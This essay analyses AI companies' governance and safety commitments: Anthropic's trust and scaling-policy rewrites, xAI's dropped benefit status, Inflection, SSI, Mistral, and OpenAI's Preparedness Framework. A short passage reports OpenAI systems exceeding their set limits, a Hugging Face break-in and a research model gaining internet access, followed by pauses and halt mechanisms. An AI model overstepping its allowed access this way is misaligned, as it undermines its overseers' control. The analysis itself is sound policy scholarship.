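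The secrecy of the trust's terms was once the easiest thing to criticize. The *Wall Street Journal* article still described them as undisclosed four days before Anthropic published its filing, more than three years after the company introduced the trust. Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the documents Anthropic then made public. In this respect, going public opened the structure to outside review more than three years of criticism had.

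### How Anthropic measures its public benefit

Directors who must balance profit against "the long-term benefit of humanity" have wide discretion, because almost any successful product can be said to help someone. Delaware requires a report every two years, but Anthropic plans to publish one every year and make it available to everyone.

The first edition, the *Public Benefit Report* by Anthropic (2026), sets out five goals: to solve the technical problems of AI safety, to make safety a universal practice backed by law, to strengthen democracy and global stability, to expand prosperity, and to share AI's benefits with everyone. The trustees contribute a closing commentary, but Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment. The foreword mostly describes good things people have done with Anthropic's product, such as tracking an Ebola outbreak and finding security flaws in software.

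Those uses may be very valuable, but they are poor evidence that the public benefit purpose affects the company's decisions, because Anthropic earns money from the same product and would have sold it without a mission. A more informative report would describe a profitable plan that the directors rejected because of the charter, how much it would have earned, and who had argued for it.

### Powers used and powers untested

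Some of Anthropic's governance powers have been used regularly, but no known use has forced the company to give up something it badly wanted.

| Power | In force since | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' right to sue over how directors balance the public benefit | 2021 | None known |
| Trust's election of directors | 2023, with a right to a majority since February 2026 | Several appointments; one seat left empty for months |
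| Trust's removal of a director | Same as above | None known |
| Trust's directors outvoting the rest of the board | April 2026; lost in May when Kreps left | None known |
| Founders' 50.1% of the general vote | November 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Employees' Class E vote | November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

Board votes are private, so the trust's directors may have won arguments that outsiders never heard about. Managers may also have dropped plans because they expected the directors to object. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit revealed such episodes involving OpenAI's safety committee, but no comparable evidence exists for Anthropic's trust. Anthropic could help its own case by disclosing any that occurred.

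The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and on 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling means that the government punished Anthropic for something it was entitled to do, so the company had evidently accepted harm instead of giving way. This is evidence about its managers' resolve, since the founders were running the company throughout and an ordinary corporation with the same leaders could have done the same. The trust's powers would face a harder test if the managers wanted to give way and the trustees did not.

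## DeepMind, xAI, Inflection and other AI companies

OpenAI could not restructure until two attorneys general agreed, and Anthropic had to publish its charter before it could sell shares to the public. Most AI companies have faced neither kind of scrutiny, so their early choices may have fared differently. There is also less public documentation of those choices, and for some companies the main source is a news report about documents the public has never seen.

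### DeepMind: conditions attached to a sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Research on large AI systems needs a rich backer. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

DeepMind's founders negotiated conditions on its sale to Google. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a profile in the magazine *1843* cited by 9to5Google. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind might build. The profile's source for the agreement was an unnamed person familiar with the deal. *Time* later reported another condition,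 that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes.

DeepMind was more than three years old by then and already had investors, so strictly speaking these conditions were added after the founding stage. They are still a good test of what founders can protect when a buyer badly wants their company.

The contract had a gap, because the board's power over AGI would begin only once someone decided that DeepMind had built it. Enforcement was also doubtful, because after the sale Google owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract. Unless the founders had also signed as individuals, it is hard to see who outside Google could have sued to enforce it. Suleyman had pushed harder for an ethics and safety board than DeepMind's other leaders, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

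DeepMind's managers later sought more secure independence from Google. They proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The founders had less leverage by 2021 than in 2014, when they could have refused to sell. Google now owned the company and paid for its research, so they could do little more than threaten to leave.

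DeepMind set up an outside panel in 2016 to review its health unit's work with Britain's public health service. Panel members reportedly questioned how much information they could see, what force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Google disbanded the panel in 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*. Google had cancelled a separate AI advisory council earlier the same month.

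In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby, who concludes that the incentives for a gradual release of AI "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. The merger made a spinout much less likely, but it gave Hassabis more say over Google's AI than he would have had as head of an independent DeepMind.

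Hassabis's use of that influence is a fair test of whether the founders' aims had survived the loss of their structure. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google made its own pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together on AI that supports national security. He may have changed his mind as the technology and world politics changed, or he may have accepted a decision he could not stop. In the Stanford data, a founder's approach was much more likely to last if the founder stayed in charge, but Google dropped the limit on military work even though Hassabis stayed.

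Some DeepMind staff still cared about the old condition but had no power to enforce it. *Time* reported that nearly 200 employees signed a letter in 2024 urging Google to drop its military contracts.

### xAI: a charter amendment that few people noticed

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC, with himself as the only director. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year and xAI to publish a report. The official description that Fan and Nguyen quote mentions only an outside standard, which a company could presumably apply to itself. Even so, a yearly public report is more than Delaware requires of its PBCs.

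xAI dropped the status in May 2024, about fourteen months after incorporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* attributes the discovery to the news channel CNBC, which found the change in state records and reported it the following year. The filing is strong evidence of what happened but says little about why. In the same month xAI closed a $6 billion funding round that valued it at $18 billion before the new money. Investors may have wanted a conventional company, or Musk may have wanted to avoid the annual report. There was no second director to object.

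Musk was already suing OpenAI at the time. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He said he didn't object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. That position is consistent with xAI having always been for-profit, but it doesn't explain why xAI gave up its duty to the public.

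In March 2025 xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Fan and Nguyen point out that Musk was on both sides of the transaction. SpaceX, his rocket company, then absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, according to the prospectus cited in Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. The Next Web (2026) reports valuations of about $250 billion for xAI and $1 trillion for SpaceX, which made the AI business about a fifth of the combined company's value.

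Money was probably a large part of the reason. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes billions of dollars in debt, little revenue, and regulators' concern after xAI's chatbot spread sexualized images. If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, the merger would have been another opportunity to drop that status. Because xAI needed a rescue, it would have had little leverage to make SpaceX adopt its charter.

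Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that SpaceX listed in June 2026 and that xAI became SpaceXAI a month later. By late November SpaceX was negotiating a merger with Tesla. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Musk has 84% of the votes in SpaceX and would have about 74% in a combined company if his high-vote shares carry over.

Musk's control of xAI has therefore lasted since the founding, but the company's duty to the public ended when he no longer wanted it. He began as sole director and still holds most of the votes after two mergers and a listing.

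### Inflection: the staff leave and the charter stays

Suleyman left Google in 2022 and founded Inflection AI with the investor Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher. They set it up as a public benefit corporation. The company made a chatbot called Pi and in June 2023 raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees but did not buy the company. Both companies announced the departures. Press reports citing unnamed sources put Microsoft's payment to Inflection at about $650 million, mostly for a license to use its models. Inflection used the money to compensate its investors. It also appointed a new chief executive and shifted from its public chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

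A takeover of Inflection, a public benefit corporation, would have required its directors to weigh the public benefit and its shareholders to vote. Its board still had to approve the license, but each employee could accept a job offer without anyone's approval. The charter stayed in force, but the company had lost most of the people who could pursue its original purpose on any scale.

Britain's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that the hiring amounted to a merger it could review, and cleared it after considering whether it harmed competition. No public body was responsible for assessing the deal's effect on Inflection's stated public benefit.

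Four months earlier, OpenAI's employees had got their way just by threatening such a move. Inflection's staff did leave, although its leaders went willingly and no board was trying to discipline them. A stronger charter would be little help to a founder worried about such departures. Long vesting periods, or pay that depends on staying, might slow them, but would also tie more of the employees' wealth to the company's share price.

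### Safe Superintelligence: a promise to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Hetzner (2024) reported that they chose the name to reflect the company's purpose. On its website, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". According to Fortune (2025), SSI also said there that it would advance its systems' capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety "always remains ahead".

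SSI has kept the first promise so far. It had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). Sequoia Capital, an SSI investor, still describes the company with the original slogan.

SSI has also kept the promise under some pressure. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists the main events. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and SSI refused. Gross then left for Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia invested $5 billion and gave SSI priority access to its next-generation hardware. An investor said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model in August, but it didn't.

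Sutskever has publicly loosened the promise. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a "straight shot" to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually. He also said SSI might release a product earlier, either because superintelligence might take longer than expected or because the public might need time to get used to powerful AI. An early release for the second reason would also give SSI feedback on how safe its systems were. SSI could therefore break its founding promise to serve the promise's original purpose, safety, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it had done so for safety or for revenue.

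It isn't clear that SSI has had to give anything up yet to keep the promise, since it may have had nothing ready to sell. It has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, or about $160 million per employee, so it hasn't needed customers. The promise would be harder to keep if SSI were running out of money and had a model that buyers would pay billions for. FutureSearch gives a 40% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

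SSI promised to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it has, because it has published no evidence about either.

### Openness at Mistral and a refusal at Affectiva

Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. They presented open models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative to the secrecy of the large American laboratories. Mistral released its first model that September under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

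Five months later Mistral offered its most capable model, Mistral Large, only through paid access, and announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. In July 2024 it released the model's successor for download but required a separate license for commercial use. In December 2025 it returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 but still kept some other models closed.

The evidence is unusually good because each of Mistral's licenses is public and dated. They show that the company narrowed its founding promise of openness within a year and later partly restored it. Commercial interest could explain both changes. A startup with an excellent model can earn more by charging for it, while one that trails its rivals may gain more from the attention a free model attracts, especially after Chinese companies began giving away strong models. Mistral's founders might also have believed in openness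 throughout and closed some models only to pay for the others. Because Mistral chooses a license for each model, it never has to abandon openness entirely.

Smaller companies' early choices are rarely so well documented. Affectiva is one such company, with no particular reputation for AI safety. Rana el Kaliouby and Rosalind Picard founded it in 2009 to commercialize their MIT research on software that recognizes emotions in faces. They decided early not to sell their software for surveillance. By el Kaliouby's account, the company was short of money in 2011 when an intelligence agency's venture arm offered about $40 million if Affectiva would work on security. The founders declined and found other investors.

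Affectiva's refusal of money it badly needed is about as clear a case as any in AI of a founding policy holding in practice. But the account comes from a founder looking back, and founders whose companies took such money have less reason to tell their stories. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought Affectiva in 2021, so a policy that had depended on two founders then depended on a new owner.

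### How the changes came about

| Company | Early choice | What tested it | Who could have refused | What remained | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Ethics board; reported ban on military use (both from the 2014 sale) | Acquisition and merger with Google Brain | The founders before the sale, Google afterwards | Hassabis's leadership; the AGI clause's status is unclear | Press reports about an unpublished contract |
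| xAI | Benefit corporation | Charter amendment, then two mergers | Musk, and shareholders with enough votes | Musk's control | Good on dates, poor on motives |
| Inflection | PBC | Microsoft's hiring of its staff | Each employee; the board for the license | The charter, without most of the staff | Good, except on the payment |
| SSI | No product before superintelligence | Meta's offer, a founder's departure, Nvidia's investment | Sutskever and his board | The promise, with looser wording | Company is almost silent |
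| Mistral | Open models | Competition and the need for revenue | Management | Openness for some models | Good; licenses are public |
| Affectiva | No surveillance work | A conditional investment, then a sale | The founders until the sale | The refusal held in 2011 | A founder's own account |

Lawyers know how to block charter amendments and mergers that would undo a governance commitment, either by requiring a supermajority or by giving an outsider a veto. As far as anyone knows, xAI had neither safeguard, so its benefit corporation status lasted only as long as Musk wanted it. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation would at least have a chance to refuse such a change.

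An acquisition briefly gives founders great bargaining power, and DeepMind's founders seem to have used it well. But once the sale closes, the buyer controls the company to which it made its promises, so the company can't be relied on to enforce them. The founders would have needed an outside party with its own right to sue, such as a charity or a trust, and a buyer might well have refused to buy on those terms.

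A company can quickly get around both kinds of protection by hiring away the staff. A supplier of computing power is well placed to do this because it can offer researchers the machines they need. This fits the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that employees and suppliers have power that no voting arrangement controls.

Early governance choices at AI startups can be undone suddenly or with little public notice. xAI gave up its benefit status with a filing that hardly anyone read, and Inflection lost most of its staff in a single deal. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate body with a formal role in governance, and both made their latest major changes in public, so someone who had studied only those two might expect early choices to erode slowly, through negotiation, with critics watching.

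### The companies nobody writes about

These six companies share people and investors, so they are not independent observations. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and Inflection. Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI, and Sutskever helped found OpenAI before SSI. One of Mistral's founders came from DeepMind. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral. A small circle of people tried several structures, partly in reaction to one another, so the results may reflect that circle's habits and unusual access to money more than they reflect AI startups in general.

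The larger problem is that some companies' governance histories are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose 200 AI startups adopt a public benefit charter in the same year. Five years later, 120 have closed, 50 still have the charter and 30 have removed it, so 63% of the surviving companies have kept it. If all 50 mention the charter on their websites, but journalists find out about only 4 of the 30 removals, an outsider would count 50 charters kept out of 54, or 93%. Someone who collected only newspaper stories would find the 4 removals and none of the 50 unchanged charters, and would get the impression that companies rarely keep them.

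The 120 closed companies are even harder to interpret. Some may have followed their charters until they closed, and a few may have failed because they did. It would be odd to count them as cases of persistence, but leaving them out would hide any failures that came from keeping to a charter.

xAI shows how easily even specialists can miss a quiet removal. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors writing specifically about AI companies' governance, still described it as a benefit corporation in spring 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. This was a company worth tens of billions of dollars whose founder was suing a rival over its corporate form. A startup with fourteen employees could drop its charter purpose without anyone outside finding out.

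Commercial databases are not a reliable substitute. FutureSearch found that profiles of SSI put its total funding at $3 billion, $6 billion, $7 billion and $14.1 billion, and that one automatically generated page listed $1.2 million in revenue although the company had no product. Sources that disagree this much about a famous company's funding are unlikely to be right about the charters of obscure companies.

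A sounder study would use state registries to list every AI company that registered as a benefit corporation in a given year, including those that later failed, and then retrieve each one's later amendments, mergers and dissolution. This would show how often formal governance choices persist. It would still miss changes like Inflection's, where the staff left but the charter stayed the same.

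## How safety commitments and review procedures have been rewritten

Safety frameworks are better documented than most governance choices because companies publish them in dated versions. Anthropic and OpenAI both issued their first in 2023, two years after Anthropic's founding and eight years after OpenAI's. Although the frameworks came after the founding stage, they can still show whether companies keep burdensome promises or loosen them after rivals do.

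### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do, and listed the safeguards each level needed. If Anthropic couldn't have the safeguards ready before it reached the next level, it would stop developing and deploying models, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying this could require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

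Anthropic had already weakened its safety promise before dropping it in 2026. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly, after consulting governments. The October 2024 version went further, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

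Anthropic also loosened its testing rules in 2024. The first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the board approved the tests in advance. The tests had to leave a safety margin that covered a model trained with six times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin.

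The 2024 version extended the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that rushing tests makes them worse and that the science couldn't support a precise margin. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay is trivial, but Anthropic still dealt with the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing the rules. It kept the standard for the missing techniques and began tracking the gaps.

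Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added new danger thresholds but dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The May version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept the main promise and describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

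By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to one of the thresholds. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research to the degree that would require a formal case about the risks of misaligned models, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Anthropic may have dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become burdensome, or because the tests had become too subjective to support a stop-or-go rule. We can't tell which from the published documents.

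### The 2026 rewrite

The 24 February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safety standards moved into the second group, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. It describes a collective action problem in which, if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

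Anthropic gave the press similar reasons. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive questions whether unilateral commitments make sense when competitors are "blazing ahead".

Whether the argument works depends on how dangerous the next model is. Suppose Halden AI, the invented company with a review board, and one rival each serve half the market. Halden's users each pose a risk of 1 unit, and the rival's each pose a risk of 4 because its safeguards are weaker, so the average risk is 2.5. If Halden pauses and all its customers switch to the rival, the average rises to 4. But if Halden's next model would raise its users' risk to 6, continuing would raise the average to 5, so pausing would be safer. Halden could also keep selling its current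 model during the pause, so many customers might stay.

The new policy does keep two promises to delay, both of which apply only to what it calls "highly capable" models:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

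Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. That may well be the usual situation, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

| Question | 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | February to July 2026 |
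|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | A model nearing the next safety level | A model reaching a capability threshold | Similar thresholds, but many of the responses are recommendations to the industry |
| What test does the policy require? | Tests fixed in advance, every three months | A case that the model is far from the threshold, every six months | A public Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
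| Who decides? | Managers, using tests the board approved | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people |
| Who can overrule them? | The board, through its general authority | The board, through its general authority | The board; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| What if rivals go ahead? | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an extreme emergency | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold unprotected | It makes no promise to pause alone |

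The approval rule for cases that rely on rivals' risks comes close to giving the trust a veto in the situation where Anthropic no longer promises to pause. The company's charter gives the trustees no such power over models. But the board only has to consult the trust before revising the policy, so it can easily take this power away.

Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the policy says are "not hard commitments". Some have produced results. One was to build a system that could find holes in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after starting with only "moderate confidence". However, Anthropic grades itself on these goals and can pick ones that don't interfere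 with a launch.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The April revisions mostly strengthened review, giving the trust the right to request an outside review, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Anthropic also clarified that it could still pause when the policy didn't require it to.

A July change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how growth can weaken a rule. The February version promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. The latest version, dated 8 July, promises them to at least 200 employees and gives everyone else a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Two hundred readers could still raise an alarm, but they will be a shrinking share of the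 staff.

Anthropic also redefined the automated research threshold twice. By July, a model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

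The July version adds a requirement that overall progress speed up. This requirement would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown elsewhere, keeping the yearly gain at 9 when it would otherwise have fallen to 3. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. But the definition also determines when the two promises to delay apply and when a heavily redacted report needs outside review, so Anthropic can postpone several duties by editing it, without deleting any of them.

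### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework as a trial version in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Under both versions, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities and must put safeguards in place before it can proceed.

| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | Risk above "medium" after safeguards blocks release; risk above "high" blocks further development | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" capability also requires them during development |
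| What test does the framework require? | Tests at every doubling of effective compute | Frequent automated tests, with deeper expert checks |
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The same |
| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions |
| What if rivals go ahead? | No clause on rivals | OpenAI may relax its requirements |

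In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its other policies. The clause on rivals lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has actually changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that overall danger won't rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the rival.

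In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival. Its 2025 framework allows it to become somewhat less careful when a rival is careless. The two provisions are compatible, but only the second is likely to be convenient for a company in a close race.

Anthropic added its exception for careless rivals six months before OpenAI did, and in 2026 it went further by dropping its unilateral promise. This fits the prediction that companies' safety policies weaken together. The companies may have copied each other or responded separately to the same competition.

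### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI made its rules stricter in 2026 after its systems twice got past the limits it had set for them, first in the Hugging Face break-in. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August and moved resources to safety.

The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so this is a plausible case of a written rule slowing a valuable product, though the break-in might have led to a pause without any framework.

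OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had stopped work before, but this time the pause covered both activities and lasted until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to foresee.

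The rules had become more concrete by 18 November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before staff can use it and again before the public can.

The earlier review fills the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since it applies before a release is in question. Review procedures can therefore become stricter as well as weaker as a company grows, and OpenAI's became stricter after visible failures. OpenAI had no founding rule to return to. It wrote the new procedures itself and can rewrite them when the memory of the incidents fades or a rival pulls ahead.

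OpenAI has since asked for common rules. In an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause in training and evaluation hurt it competitively and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. It wants developers to agree on capability limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. It hasn't defined the first limit, so the proposal doesn't yet restrict anyone.

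### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, months after giving up its promise to do so. In September its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

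Halden AI kept its review rule but stopped delaying launches under it, while Anthropic delayed a model after deleting its own rule. A founder's intentions can therefore outlast the document that expressed them, at least while the founder is in charge. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic decided how long the delay would last and could have ended it at any time, and the public knows about it mainly because Amodei announced it.

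Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a two-week wait for each model generation far too short. He supposes that AI, once it begins improving itself, needs six more generations to reach extreme capability. The waits would then total 6 × 14 = 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because Anthropic could continue its research with older models during the waits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees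 that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the technology has great benefits. He also believes that responsible companies lead others to adopt their practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If he is right, imitation can strengthen safety policies as well as weaken them. His evidence is his own recollection, and recruits who want to please a new employer may exaggerate.

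The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when researchers and other prominent figures called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement. According to The Next Web, the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cited its February decision to drop the promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which published a condemnation of Anthropic's race toward self-improving AI (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

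The number of signatures shows that the February change violated what many outsiders expected of Anthropic, but not whether the old promise would have made anyone safer. Hannan and colleagues would predict this kind of anger when an organization contradicts its identity. In their theory the anger should also harm the company, but investors bought all the shares on offer. Amodei announced the delay twelve days after the statement. He may have been responding to the criticism, although a delay of at least six weeks may have begun before the criticism did.

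### Scoring the promises

Two studies have scored many companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight promises that companies began making to the US government in July 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question where its own public documents showed that the answer was yes.

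The 16 companies averaged 53% of the 30 possible points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, which three questions covered. They averaged 17% on those questions, and 11 of them earned no points.

A low score could mean that a company broke a promise or that it didn't disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight promises called for public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company that secured its model weights but disclosed nothing about it would score zero on that promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so the promise about weights hardly applies to them. The study also stops at the end of 2024 and scores each company only once, so the 53% doesn't measure whether the promises lasted or changed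 what companies did.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%.

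| Area | Median score | Best practice found among the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy arrangements that already exist elsewhere. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also leave the hardest decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" instead of a commitment to pause.

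The 18% median isn't directly comparable with the scores for the White House promises, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence that a company had acted, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared written policies with an ideal. A company could score well on paper and ignore its policy, or work carefully under a vague one. Scoring also requires judgment, and the criteria mostly cover whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company replaced two months later.

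Stelling and colleagues looked at revisions as well as single versions and found that some commitments had weakened without a clear reason. Anthropic's changelogs make its changes easier to judge, even for people who reject its reasons. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if several companies measure their risks against one another's, they could all lower their standards together while each remained about as safe as the rest.

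### What the state laws make compulsory

California, New York and Illinois have turned part of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

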